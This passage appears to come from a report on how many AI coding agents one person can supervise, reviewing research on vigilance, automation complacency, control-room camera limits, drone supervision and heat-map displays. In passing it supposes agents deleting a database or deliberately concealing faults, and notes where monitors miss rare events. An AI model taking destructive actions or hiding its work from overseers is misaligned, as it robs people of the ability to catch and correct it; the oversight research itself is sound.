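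Jarrett (2009) describes the first experiment, in which 84 undergraduates did a word task and then a second task. Finishing the word task reduced its interference with the second only if the students had worked on it under time pressure. Leroy explains on her UW Bothell research page, *Sophie Leroy*, that residue arises easily when people leave work unfinished or expect to have to rush it later. Supervising agents seems likely to cause residue, because each agent's task is usually unfinished when the overseer turns away. But an experiment with two tasks in sequence cannot show how much residue a dozen agents would leave.

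### What people can follow in parallel

People can follow several moving objects at once if they do not have to make a decision about each one. In *Tracking Multiple Independent Targets* (1988), Pylyshyn and Storm showed viewers ten identical crosses and made up to five of them flash. All ten then moved unpredictably for several seconds while the viewers tried to keep track of the ones that had flashed. With five targets, the viewers gave the right answer more than 80% of the time. Pylyshyn and Storm calculated that someone whose attention jumped from one target to the next would have been right only about 40% of the time.

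Many later experiments put the limit at about four objects, but it depends on the display. *How Many Objects Can You Track?* (Alvarez and Franconeri, 2007) found that people could track up to eight slow objects, but only one if it moved fast enough. *Tracking Multiple Objects Is Limited Only by Object Spacing* (Franconeri, Jonathan and Scimeca, 2010) attributes this to crowding, because fast objects pass close to one another more often. Other researchers argue that speed itself also has an effect.

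Four is also a common estimate of how many items people can hold in working memory, the short-term store they use while thinking. In *The Capacity of Visual Working Memory for Features and Conjunctions*, Luck and Vogel (1997) briefly showed people a set of coloured squares, then, a second later, another set that was either identical or had one colour changed. People were nearly perfect with up to three squares and got steadily worse from four upwards. *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (Cowan, 2001) reviews many such experiments and puts the limit at three to five chunks, where a chunk is anything a person remembers as a single unit. The limit is lower for complicated objects. Using a similar test, Alvarez and Cavanagh (2004) estimated a capacity of 4.4 items for plain colours but only 1.6 for shaded cubes.

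The limit of about four therefore cannot be applied directly to supervision. Someone tracking four crosses has to follow their positions, but does not have to diagnose faults or choose actions. The memory limit applies to information that is no longer in view, and a display can keep each agent's status on the screen. Chunks also vary in size. A programmer may remember the state of a familiar project as one chunk, while a few lines of unfamiliar code fill their memory. Staying within the limit does not guarantee good supervision either. The operators in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment had only four drones, but problems they did not notice lasted more than four minutes on average.

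### Watching for a long time

During the Second World War, radar operators had to watch for hours for faint marks that rarely appeared. Norman Mackworth imitated their work with a clock test, which he described in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). A pointer moved round a blank dial in one-second steps. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, it jumped two steps instead of one. In a two-hour session, people missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

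This fall in detection is called the vigilance decrement. According to *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (2019), a literature survey, researchers have since published thousands of reports on sustained attention. People may detect fewer signals because they become less sensitive to them or less willing to report them. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, varied how obvious the signals were to separate these explanations. They found evidence of both, and also of more frequent lapses, in which people missed even obvious signals.

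Researchers disagree about why detection declines during long periods of watching. In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argue that continuous watching overloads people. Watchers rate it as demanding, and their detection falls more steeply when events come quickly or when they have to compare each event with one in memory. Others argue that monotonous work demands too little attention, so the mind wanders. Overseers need breaks or fewer streams if they are overloaded, but more to do if they are underloaded.

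Some experiments support giving people more to do. The driving survey describes work by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in which people monitored an automated system better after taking over its job for a while. It also describes an experiment by Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), who switched control between person and machine every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. People performed better with the shorter cycles but had to work harder, so the method has limited use for someone already busy with other agents.

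Watching more sources can reduce detection from the first minutes. In the 1950s, Jerison and Wallis found that people watching three Mackworth clocks missed far more signals from the beginning than people watching one, which left little room for their performance to decline. Steady detection over a shift therefore does not prove that an overseer is performing well. Experiments in simulated control rooms test the effect of added sources with more realistic material, using camera feeds or patient signals.

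### Rare problems and unnoticed changes

People miss more problems when problems are rare, even if they can search at their own pace. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among other objects in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. This is called the low-prevalence effect. After many images without a tool, people tend to stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report anything.

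Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that people missed rare targets simply because they pressed the "nothing there" key too quickly. When participants could correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. But it persisted in later experiments with harder images, and it also occurs in medical work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of those cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same 100 images as a separate set.

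The mammograms were identical, so the difference came from how often the radiologists encountered cancer. So a test of human oversight in which half of the agents go wrong will probably overstate the share of faults the same people would catch in ordinary work, where faults are rarer.

People can also miss a large change in plain sight if something interrupts their view as it happens. Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, alternated two versions of a photograph with an 80-millisecond blank screen between them. People found the difference in about one second when there was no blank screen. With it, they took nearly 5 seconds when the change was to something of central interest in the scene and nearly 11 seconds when it was not.

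A blank screen between two images can cause change blindness by hiding the movement that normally draws the eye to a change. Switching between full-screen windows does the same. When a programmer returns to a window, its contents may have changed, but no movement shows where. They have to remember the earlier state or rely on a record of what has changed.

### Relying on automation that usually works

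People tend to check monitoring software less when it has been working well. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) demonstrated this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Their participants used a simplified flight simulation in which they simultaneously kept a marker on target, managed fuel and watched engine gauges. An automated system handled gauge malfunctions, and participants had to step in when it failed.

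For some participants, the system dealt with a constant share of malfunctions, either 14 or 9 of every 16. For the others, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes. People with the constant system noticed only about a third of its failures, while people with the changing system noticed about four-fifths. When the gauges were their only job, people caught nearly all of the failures even with the constant system. So they could see the failures, but they paid less attention to the gauges when they had other jobs to do.

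The automation in this experiment failed often, two or seven times every ten minutes. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested automation that failed only once in a 30-minute session. People who had other tasks were more likely to miss the failure if it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten.

Parasuraman and Manzey review this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and find complacency in both novices and experts. It appears when other tasks compete for attention, and simple practice does not eliminate it. They see it as more than laziness, since checking reliable automation less often is a sensible way to divide limited attention. But people then check too seldom to catch the failures that remain. When false alerts are frequent, people may also stop responding to alerts at all.

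Complacency also occurs outside the laboratory. The driving survey cites a study in which Banks and colleagues (2018) watched video of people driving a Tesla with Autopilot on, and saw signs of complacency and excessive trust. In an experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995), people who had to take over after the automation failed responded more slowly than people who had been doing the task by hand all along, though the difference was smaller when the automation had done only part of the task.

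### From simple signals to an agent's work

The two-signal experiments show that choosing, comparing and retrieving from memory compete with one another, even in tasks that take a second. Judging whether a coding agent has misunderstood its instructions requires all three for minutes at a time, and the laboratory evidence gives no reason to expect that people can do this for two agents at once. This competition matters more than the half-second delay, which makes no practical difference to someone who spends four minutes reading an agent's work.

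The vigilance figures apply less well to supervising agents. A double jump of Mackworth's pointer left no trace, whereas an agent's log stays available, so an overseer whose mind wanders for a minute can scroll back. Reading a log is also less monotonous than watching a pointer. The lapse still matters if the agent does something irreversible during that minute, such as deleting a database. A mistake in an agent's reasoning can also be harder to recognise than a double jump, because it may look like good work even to an attentive reader.

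Ordinary trouble with coding agents was not rare in the session logs that Tang and colleagues studied, so the low-prevalence effect is more relevant to destructive commands or deliberate concealment, which an overseer might see only once in several months. Experience did not protect the radiologists from the effect, but it could be considerably larger or smaller when people read code or agents' logs than when they read mammograms.

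The complacency experiments resemble the programmer's situation most closely, because a person supervising several agents nearly always has another one to attend to. But an agent's tasks vary more than a gauge's display does from session to session, and an experienced developer may check the risky tasks more carefully. Even so, after an agent has handled routine work well for weeks, its overseer may check it less, including when it gets a task it cannot do.

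## Simulated control rooms with more and more streams

To find out how many camera feeds to give one guard, researchers simulate control-room work, vary the number of streams, and record what people miss or how late they respond. Experiments with tones and coloured squares show which kinds of thinking interfere with one another, but not how many feeds to assign.

### Camera feeds

In *Monitoring up to 16 Synthetic Television Pictures Showing a Great Deal of Movement*, Tickner and Poulton (1973) had people watch feeds from a prison and look for suspicious events. Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler (2013) report in *Looking for trouble* that these people detected 83% of the events with four screens, 84% with nine and 64% with 16. The share of events they missed therefore more than doubled between nine screens and 16. Without false-alarm rates, we can't tell whether people with 16 screens overlooked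 more events or became more reluctant to report doubtful ones. In a 1997 study with scenes from town centres, Wallace and colleagues also found that observers detected fewer targets as the number of scenes increased.

Whether a guard should have 16 screens instead of nine depends on who else would watch the other seven. Suppose each camera shows ten suspicious events a day and the prison percentages apply. With nine screens, a guard would catch about 76 of 90 events and miss 14. With 16, he would catch about 102 of 160 and miss 58. If nobody else would watch the seven extra cameras, the guard would catch about 26 more events a day by taking them on. But two guards with eight screens each would catch about 134 of the 160.

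Control room designers use a rule of thumb with similar numbers. In *Human Factors of CCTV*, Schreibers, Landman and Pikaar (2012) surveyed about 40 publications and found none that put the limit for one person above 16 feeds. Wood and Clarke (2006), who ran field experiments in road and rail control, gave the most specific advice. For general surveillance, they recommended at most 16 pictures if there is little movement and at most nine if there is a lot. For reliable target detection, they recommended that the operator concentrate on one picture, with the other screens blank until an alarm or event activates them.

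The limit of nine busy pictures fits the prison results, in which detection held up with nine moving pictures and fell with 16. Tickner, Poulton and two colleagues had also published *Monitoring 16 Television Screens Showing Little Movement* in 1972, and its subject matches the other half of the rule. The rule may come from these two experiments, but Schreibers and colleagues trace it only to Wood and Clarke. For the general limit of 16, they cite a 1996 European standard, the town-centre study and a 2003 paper on railway cameras.

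Schreibers and colleagues warn that the experiments behind such figures are poorly documented. Many reports omit the size of the screens, the resolution or the viewing distance, and all of them concern analogue equipment. The rule also doesn't cover what share of events a person watching 16 quiet pictures will miss, or how long they can keep watching. Wood and Clarke found that operators stay more attentive if they work in 20-minute blocks with five-minute rests.

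Operators' own estimates of how many screens they can watch vary widely. In interviews by Wallace and Diffley (1998), 82% of operators reported confidence in watching up to 16 screens, and 50% felt comfortable with up to four. Comfort is a poor guide to detection, since participants in the prison experiment did as well with nine screens as with four. Comfort may be a better guide to effort. When Weitenberg and colleagues gave people 12 pictures on three screens for short, busy sessions, they rated the work as intense but acceptable.

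Even four pictures can be too many if the task is to find a small object. Before a trial of new traffic controls on the M42, an English motorway, Wood, Freer and Pierce asked ten operators to look for objects on the hard shoulder. The operators found them more reliably when they checked one picture at a time than when they checked four together, but they took somewhat longer. An operator who checks many cameras this carefully will therefore take longer to get back to each one.

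Experienced operators may watch one feed at a time instead of the whole wall of screens. Stainer and colleagues tracked the eyes of two operators in a Scottish police control room that displayed feeds from about 100 cameras on 47 screens. Each operator also had a separate screen that could show any one feed. The operators spent more than 90% of their time looking at this screen in every session, and one of them never looked at the wall in two of his three sessions. They chose feeds by place and time of day, so they watched nightclubs closely at night but seldom in the morning.

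The recordings cover only 90 minutes, and one of the operators had trained the other, so other operators may work differently. But they show that an operator with 100 feeds available does not necessarily watch all of them. In earlier studies that Stainer and colleagues cite, untrained people were as good as trained operators at predicting whether a single video would turn violent. Experience may therefore help operators more in choosing a camera than in judging its picture. Operators who choose which cameras to watch are likely to miss trouble in places where they don't expect it.

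### Patients on cardiac telemetry

Some hospitals employ people to watch many patients' heart signals from another room or building. In *Patient Load Effects on Response Time to Critical Arrhythmias in Cardiac Telemetry*, Segall, Hobbs and colleagues (2015) tested how many patients one such person can watch. They assigned 42 telemetry technicians and nurses to watch 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients in a four-hour simulation.

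Most of the signals were recordings from real patients. The participants documented events and reported them by phone, as they would at work. One simulated patient went into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping blood, and the researchers timed how long each participant took to report it.

Reports came later as the number of patients rose, and the trend was statistically significant. People with 48 patients missed the researchers' goal of responding in less than 20 seconds significantly more often than people with any of the smaller loads. Their handling of less critical events also declined.

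A commentary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, cites this result as showing that responsibility for more than 40 patients significantly delays the identification of serious heart rhythms. But the trial had no group monitoring between 40 and 48 patients, so it cannot show where in that range the extra failures begin. It also doesn't establish that 40 is safe, because response times rose across the whole range of loads.

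The trial's main strengths are that its participants did this work for a living and that the emergency came during a long watch. Random assignment also makes it unlikely that the people with 48 patients were slower to begin with. But each load had only about eight people, and each faced one cardiac arrest, so the failure rate at any load is based on about eight responses. The participants also knew they were in an experiment. On a ward where weeks can pass without an arrest, the low-prevalence effect could make people slower.

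The 20-second goal covers noticing and reporting, but not the time a nurse needs to reach the bed. According to AHRQ PSNet, false alarms are so frequent that a clinician often has to go and look at the patient, and this may take longer to arrange from a remote location.

### Missiles, robots and drones

People who supervise vehicles usually have to act as well as notice. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007), 42 US Navy personnel redirected missiles in flight to urgent new targets. Each person supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles, which flew themselves. With 16, people did significantly worse on three measures of performance and knew less about the state of their missiles. The results also supported the 70% threshold for utilisation.

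People can supervise fewer robots when each one needs more guidance. In *How Search and Its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, Wang, Lewis and colleagues (2009) had people search a disaster site for victims with 4, 8 or 12 simulated robots, setting each robot's path and controlling its camera. Participants performed better with eight robots than with four, but worse with 12 than with eight. Performance per robot fell with every increase, as the queueing calculation would predict. But that calculation also predicts that total output levels off, and it fell with 12 robots, so the larger team must have made people less effective overall.

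*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) compares earlier experiments in which operators handled four or five vehicles when the automation waited for their approval, and 8 to 12 when it acted unless they objected. This is consistent with the theoretical advantage of a veto over approval, but the experiments also used different tasks, so the veto may not account for the whole difference.

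Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared software that acts only with a person's approval to software that acts unless a person vetoes it. Twelve people each supervised one, two and four simulated drones, and they performed clearly better with approval than with either the veto or manual control. Complacency may be part of the reason, since a veto works only if people notice a bad decision in time. In a later experiment by Cummings and colleagues, more frequent software prompts to revise plans increased operators' workload and led to worse results overall.

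Porat and colleagues studied noticing faults separately from directing the drones. They had expert drone operators from the Israeli military work in a simulated control room, starting with "health monitoring", or checking engines, communications and other systems for faults. Five men with four to seven years' experience did this with a series of displays.

The original display showed 13 readings for one drone at a time, and the operators compared each reading with a paper checklist. Each of the five drones took five minutes to check, so a full round took 25 minutes. The operators needed 13 minutes on average to find the source of a fault. They were exhausted within an hour and could not imagine supervising a sixth drone.

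Porat and colleagues then put all the drones on the screen together and marked each reading as normal, a warning or a fault. The average time to detect a fault fell to five seconds and stayed there when they doubled the number of drones to ten. Operators still took two minutes to check one drone fully, but they no longer had to finish a round to discover a problem.

Next, the researchers grouped the readings into four categories and added drones one at a time, up to 20. Operators reported a high workload and a feeling of losing control when the 17th arrived. With a single icon for each drone on a map, they managed 15 to 17. The map version also raised an alert when a drone left its route, which cut the time operators took to notice from three minutes to five seconds.

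In the last version, operators could open a graph of any reading over time. This helped them find the source of a fault faster, in less than five minutes in 95% of cases. But the graph also gave them more diagnosing to do, so they spent more time on each fault and had too little left to investigate all of them. The number of drones they could supervise fell to ten.

The figure of 15 drones is uncertain. The same five men used every version in the same order, at least a month apart, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Porat and colleagues also based the limit partly on when operators felt they were losing control, and did not report the share of faults missed at each fleet size.

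Operators who also directed the drones' cameras reached their limit much sooner. Ten experts followed a moving car through a city with one drone and with a pair, where the second drone positioned itself to suit the first. They kept the car locked in view 42% of the time with the pair and 31% with one drone. Many set one camera to a wide view and the other to a close-up. The second stream helped because it showed the same car from another angle and needed almost no separate control.

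With three drones, the same ten people had to guard a building with several entrances, track a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Each scenario lasted four minutes and contained eight events. Seven people gave up before the end, and the other three finished with only partial success.

In a later study, single operators did manage three drones, using tools that could move a camera automatically through a list of points or make one drone follow another. All three drones watched traffic at one building, and the operators missed 3% of the vehicles that entered or left. With four drones, operators felt lost, and some ignored at least one video feed. Porat and colleagues conclude that one expert can direct no more than three drones at this level of automation.

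A fourth drone may not have been worth the effort anyway. Porat and colleagues cite Shaferman and Shima, who calculated that in similar urban missions the first two drones contributed most to the area covered and any beyond four added almost nothing.

### Adding more operators

A second person could take half the streams or watch all of them alongside the first. Suppose one guard watching 16 camera feeds catches 64% of the events, as in the prison experiment. If two guards take eight feeds each, they should catch about 84%. If both watch all 16 and their misses are independent, they both miss 0.36 × 0.36 = 13% of the events, so together they catch 87%.

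But two guards watching the same wall of screens are unlikely to miss events independently. When Howard and colleagues showed people four camera clips at once, viewers looked more at the clips that seemed more suspicious. Two guards would therefore tend to watch the same picture and overlook the same quiet ones. Dividing the feeds between them makes someone responsible for each, but they then have to hand over any event that moves from one guard's cameras to the other's.

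Porat and colleagues compared single operators who had the camera tools with teams that had one person per drone and no camera tools. Everyone watched the same kind of scene, with vehicles entering and leaving a building.

| | Two drones, team of two | Two drones, one person | Three drones, team of three | Three drones, one person |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Missed exits | 2% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Missed entrances | 3% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
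| Missed suspicious vehicles | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Repeated reports of the same vehicle | 15% | 5% | 25% | 8% |
| Time for the mission to settle | 10 min | 2 min | 13 min | 3.5 min |

With two drones, a second person barely improved detection. Even without the tools, a single operator missed only 2% of exits and 4% of entrances. The pairs found the work so calm that it was boring, while the single operators found it challenging but not overloading. With three drones, the team missed significantly fewer vehicles, but a quarter of its reports were repeats, and it needed 13 minutes to settle into the mission. Teams of four with four drones talked incessantly and repeated so many reports that Porat and colleagues struggled to analyse the results.

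Only the single operators had the tools, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding people. A team with a shared list of reported vehicles might have avoided many of the repeats. Porat and colleagues later built tools for teams, including one that showed each operator which drone had the best view of a target. They recommend two drones per operator, or three when necessary, and teams for areas that do not overlap.

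Operators can also share a pool of machines. In *Teams Organization and Performance in Multi-Human/Multi-Robot Teams*, Lewis, Wang and colleagues (2010) had 30 pairs of people run 24 simulated search robots. Some pairs divided the robots between them, some had one person lead while the other assisted, and others shared authority over all 24. The pairs who shared authority got better results. But the pairs settled on these arrangements themselves, so people who worked well together may have been more likely to share.

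Queueing theory supports sharing agents between overseers when sharing doesn't slow the overseers down. In the earlier queueing example, one overseer has six coding agents, and each agent waits 5.7 minutes on average. The average wait is the same for two overseers who each handle six agents separately. If they share all 12 agents and whoever is free takes the next request, it falls to 3.9 minutes, because neither overseer is ever idle while two or more agents need help.

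In a shared pool, however, an overseer often takes over an agent that a colleague last handled and has to find out what it was doing. If this adds an average of one minute to each interaction, the wait rises to 7.1 minutes, longer than if the agents were kept separate. Sharing therefore suits requests that a newcomer can understand quickly.

### Why the limits differ

The experiments put the point at which performance falls anywhere from three streams to more than 40.

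| Task | Streams | Measure | Where performance fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison cameras (Tickner and Poulton) | 4, 9 or 16 | Suspicious events detected | Between 9 and 16 |
| Town-centre cameras (Wallace and colleagues) | Increasing number of scenes | Targets detected | Declined as scenes were added |
| Heart signals (Segall and colleagues) | 16 to 48 | Time to report a cardiac arrest | Slower as load rose; most failures to meet the goal at 48 |
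| Missiles (Cummings and Guerlain) | 8, 12 or 16 | Three performance measures | At 16 |
| Search robots (Wang and colleagues) | 4, 8 or 12 | Search performance | Between 8 and 12 |
| Drone faults (Porat and colleagues) | 5 to 20 | Detection time and reported control | After 15 to 17; after 10 with trend graphs |
| Drone cameras, three separate tasks (Porat and colleagues) | 3 | Scenarios completed | Most operators gave up at 3 |
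| Drone cameras, one building (Porat and colleagues) | 2, 3 or 4 | Vehicles missed | At 4 |

Much of the variation comes from how often something happens. The operators with three drones faced an event every 30 seconds. If each took 20 seconds to handle, that would have filled two-thirds of their time, not counting the time they spent watching for the next one. At the highest load, the telemetry watchers had 16 times as many streams, but only one of their patients went into cardiac arrest in four hours. They also had to document routine events, so having more patients added to their work but not to the number of emergencies.

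Movement attracts attention. In a quiet scene, a person climbing a fence may be the only thing moving, so an operator can notice it from the corner of the eye. In a busy street, there is movement everywhere, so operators have to look at each picture to check whether anything is wrong. This would explain why the camera rule allows 16 quiet pictures but only nine busy ones. Some control rooms rotate several feeds through one screen, but Schreibers and colleagues cite guidance against this because changing pictures make movement harder to detect in peripheral vision.

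Streams are also easier to combine when they are similar or show the same place. When three drones watched one building, the operator had three views of one situation and one set of rules for what to report. When the drones watched a building, a moving vehicle and a shoreline, the operator had to recall a different set of rules at each switch. The three-drone experiments also used different tools, so the difference in results can't be attributed to similarity alone. Supervising a dozen coding agents on unrelated projects is more like watching the three separate targets.

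The telemetry and drone-fault displays also condense each stream far more than a camera does. A heart signal is a single trace with a familiar shape, and the drone operators had software that compared every reading with its normal range. Their five-second detection time depended on the software recognising the fault. A fault that left all 13 readings normal would have produced no warning, however few drones the operator had.

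Having to act can reduce the limit more than additional streams do. Porat and colleagues showed this with slow ground robots that patrolled a border fence and met about 100 obstacles, hazards and faults in an hour. When one person drove a robot and another watched the fence, they missed 3% of the obstacles and 2% of the hazards on the fence. One person doing both jobs for one robot missed 6% of the obstacles and 5% of the hazards, and took nine seconds instead of three to identify a hazard.

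The same operators then watched the cameras of five robots without driving any of them. They missed 4% of the obstacles and 3% of the hazards, fewer than when they both drove and watched a single robot. Only three people took part, so the percentages are uncertain. The robots still needed drivers, so the result does not show that one person can run five robots.

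## Experiments on heat maps and other summary displays

In a study by Porat and colleagues, drone operators noticed faults within seconds once software marked each reading as normal, a warning or a fault. Those marks showed only each drone's current state, while a stacked heat map also shows the recent past. It can fit hours of activity from dozens of streams on one screen, but only because its designer discards most of the data.

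### Building a stacked heat map

The designer chooses a value to show, divides time into bins, reduces the readings in each bin to one number, turns that number into a colour, and puts the rows in some order. For stream i and time bin j,

colour of cell (i, j) = C(f(readings of stream i during bin j)),

where f is the rule that reduces many readings to one number and C is the colour scale.

Which agent looks worse on a heat map can depend on whether the colour shows the number of errors or the share of actions that fail. An agent that makes 4 errors in 200 actions looks worse than one that makes 3 errors in 5 actions if the colour shows the number of errors, but better if it shows the share that fail, which is 2% for the first agent and 60% for the second.

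The width of the bins depends on how much time the map has to cover. A screen 1,920 pixels wide can show eight hours with four pixels for each minute, but if it shows a week, each column of pixels covers more than five minutes. The order of the readings within a bin is lost, so a score that rises for five minutes looks the same as one that falls. The position of the bin boundaries also affects what the map shows. Suppose a map averages over ten-minute bins and a score jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 for exactly ten minutes. If those ten minutes line up with a bin, the map has one cell at 0.9, but if they start halfway through a bin, it has two cells at 0.5.

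The reduction rule determines which kinds of trouble remain visible. Suppose a cell covers one minute and 60 readings, of which 59 are 0.1 and one is 0.9. The mean is (59 × 0.1 + 0.9)/60 = 0.11, barely above normal, while the maximum is 0.9. Other rules and other patterns give different results:

| Readings in the cell | Mean | Maximum | 95th percentile | Share above 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
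| 60 at 0.1 (normal) | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0% |
| 59 at 0.1, one at 0.9 (spike) | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2% |
| 50 at 0.1, ten at 0.9 (burst) | 0.23 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 17% |
| 60 at 0.3 (steady rise) | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0% |

Shading each cell by its mean makes the steady rise look worse than the burst, while shading by the maximum makes a single stray reading look as bad as ten. The 95th percentile omits the spike, and the share of readings above 0.5 omits the steady rise. A designer who wants to show both spikes and slow drift therefore needs two numbers per cell, such as a shade for the mean and a dot wherever the maximum passes a limit.

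The maximum also works badly with noisy scores. If harmless activity produces a reading of 0.9 once in every 1,000 readings, about 6% of one-minute cells with 60 readings each will be dark, or 28 cells in a map of 8 rows and 60 columns. With ten-minute cells of 600 readings each, 45% will be dark. Longer bins therefore darken more of the map when cells show the maximum, although they make a spike paler when cells show the mean.

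A heat map's colour scale can make rare events nearly invisible. Brendan Gregg, an engineer who builds tools for analysing computer performance, describes this in *Visualizing System Latency* (2010). His maps plot time horizontally and the delay of disk operations vertically, and the shade of each cell shows how many operations had that delay. If the fullest cell gets the darkest shade and the others are scaled in proportion, unusually slow operations, which are often the ones an engineer is looking for, may be too pale to see because they can make up less than 1% of the total. A palette with more contrasting colours makes them easier to see, but people can then no longer judge from the shades how much larger one count is than another.

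Elsewhere Gregg ranks the cells by value and spreads the shades evenly over the ranking, so every map uses the full range. This would be a poor choice for a live map of risk scores, because the worst cell would be dark even on a night when nothing went wrong. A scale from zero to the highest value on screen has a similar fault, because one extreme stream makes all the others pale. With a fixed scale, each colour represents the same score every day.

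Normal scores also differ between streams. On a common scale, a stream that usually scores 0.5 always looks worse than one that usually scores 0.1, even when the second has just risen to 0.4. If each row has its own scale, the rise stands out, but the overseer can no longer compare rows. A stream that has stopped sending data needs its own colour, such as grey, because white cells would make it look like the stream with the lowest scores.

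### Lasagna plots and maps of busy processors

Medical researchers use stacked heat maps to compare many patients over time. The usual chart, known as a spaghetti plot, draws one line per patient on shared axes, and the overlapping lines become hard to follow. In *Lasagna Plots* (2010), Swihart and colleagues proposed giving each person a horizontal layer and using colour to show the value.

When a heat map has a row for each person and a column for each point in time, the patterns it shows depend on how it is sorted. Sorting whole rows by a characteristic, such as diagnosis, puts similar people together, so the patterns they share form visible blocks. Sorting the values within each column separately shows how the group as a whole changes over time. This is useful for studying a disease, but it can't identify a patient who needs help because a row no longer represents one person.

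Gregg's *Heat Maps* traces computer engineers' use of heat maps in performance analysis to at least 1995, when Richard McDougall's program taztool mapped which parts of a disk a computer was reading and writing. Gregg's heat maps of delays first appeared in a Sun Microsystems product in 2008.

Monitoring a data centre is the closest engineering equivalent to supervising many agents at once. Gregg (2011), in *Utilization Heat Maps*, tried about ten ways of showing how busy 5,312 virtual processors on more than 300 servers were over 60 seconds. For one server with 16 processors, he used a grid with a row for each processor and a column for each second, shaded by how busy the processor was. The grid made it obvious that one processor was busy the whole time while the others had only bursts of work. When he put the grids of all the servers side by side, the busy servers appeared as red rectangles,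 even though each reading took up little more than one pixel.

A line chart worked for 16 processors but failed for 5,312. The only visible pattern was a set of horizontal lines that the program had drawn last, and they vanished when Gregg shuffled the drawing order. A line for the average was readable but hid individual processors. If one of 16 goes from idle to fully busy, the average rises by only 6.25 percentage points. Adding a line for the maximum shows whether at least one device is fully busy, but not how many are. The number matters for disks because many disks are often fully busy for a few seconds in normal operation, while one or two on their own can mean that a drive is failing.

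In Gregg's preferred heat map, the vertical axis shows how busy a processor is, instead of giving each processor its own row. The shade shows how many processors are that busy at that moment, so a dark line along the top means that several are fully busy. This works for any number of processors, but the viewer has to look elsewhere to identify the busy ones. An overseer who has to step in needs to know which stream has the problem, so this kind of map can supplement a stacked heat map but not replace it.

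Such heat maps can help people notice patterns they cannot explain. Gregg expected to see random delays while 22 disks did a simple writing task, but he saw lines that rose and fell like cracks in ice. He established that each line came from one disk, but not why the slopes changed. Gregg invented this use of heat maps, so his examples show what an expert can discover with one. They do not measure how often other people would miss the same patterns.

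### Colour rows, line charts and horizon graphs

Controlled experiments compare a row of colour with a small line chart for each stream and with a horizon graph. A horizon graph is a filled line chart cut into horizontal bands, which are laid on top of one another with darker colours for higher bands. If one band covers 0 to 50 and the next 50 to 100, a value of 75 appears as a full pale band with a dark area covering half its height. Using two bands halves the height of the chart, but the reader has to unstack them mentally.

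In *Sizing the Horizon*, Heer, Kong and Agrawala (2009) measured how the number of bands in a horizon graph affects readers' accuracy and speed. Participants saw two charts with one marked point on each, said which point was higher, and estimated the difference on a scale from −100 to 100. In the first experiment, 18 engineering students used horizon graphs with two, three or four bands. Their estimates were off by about 4 units on average with two or three bands and by 5.6 with four. They took 2.9 seconds longer with three bands than with two, and another 1.9 seconds longer with four.

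In the second experiment, 30 students used ordinary line charts, charts with negative values flipped upwards in another colour, and flipped charts with two bands. The charts were 48, 24, 12 or 6 pixels high. Flipping did not measurably worsen performance, but banding added about two seconds to each estimate. Charts without bands were about as accurate at 24 pixels as at 48, but less accurate at smaller sizes. Accuracy with two bands stayed nearly constant, so at 12 and 6 pixels the banded charts were at least as accurate as the others. Heer and colleagues could predict the error in small charts from the height a chart would have with its bands unfolded and its negative values flipped back. Below 24 pixels, each halving of that height added about 4 units of error.

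A screen 1,080 pixels high fits 45 charts that are each 24 pixels high, or 180 that are each 6 pixels high, without gaps or labels. A designer showing a few dozen streams may therefore not need colour rows.

In a follow-up, eight students also tried charts as little as 2 pixels high, which is close to a row of colour. They reported judging values by colour at that size, and their estimates were less accurate than with bands. Heer and colleagues therefore recommend bands over colour for reading exact values. Even so, the students picked the higher of the two points at least 96% of the time. Very small rows may be enough for an overseer who only needs to know which of two streams looks worse. The experiment did not test whether people could find those streams themselves, because the experimenters had marked the points in advance.

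In *Graphical Perception of Multiple Time Series*, Javed, McDonnel and Elmqvist had sixteen students answer questions about two, four or eight series shown together. The displays were lines on shared axes, overlapping filled areas, separate line charts and separate horizon graphs. None showed a series as a row of colours.

| Question | Fastest displays |
|---|---|
| Which series is highest at one given moment? | Those with shared axes |
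| Which series rises most over the whole period? | Lines on shared axes and separate line charts |
| Which series is highest, when each has its own marked moment? | Those with a separate chart for each series |

The type of display affected speed but made no significant difference to the number of correct answers. More series made people both slower and less accurate, whichever display they used. Horizon graphs were the slowest display for finding the highest series at one moment, which was the quickest task with the other displays. In an informal follow-up, four experienced people worked with up to 16 series, and as the number of series increased, their times grew more slowly with separate charts than with shared axes.

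Overseers are more likely to face the third question than the first, because agents working on different projects tend to go wrong at different times. This favours separate rows, whether they show lines or colour.

Colour has its clearest advantage when people have to judge averages. In *Comparing Averages in Time Series Data*, Correll, Albers and colleagues found that people were significantly better at finding the part of a series with the highest average when they used a strip of colour rather than a line graph. This is because people can take in the overall colour of an area quickly, whereas with a line graph they have to combine many separate heights. Fluctuations in a line also distort people's impression of its average level.

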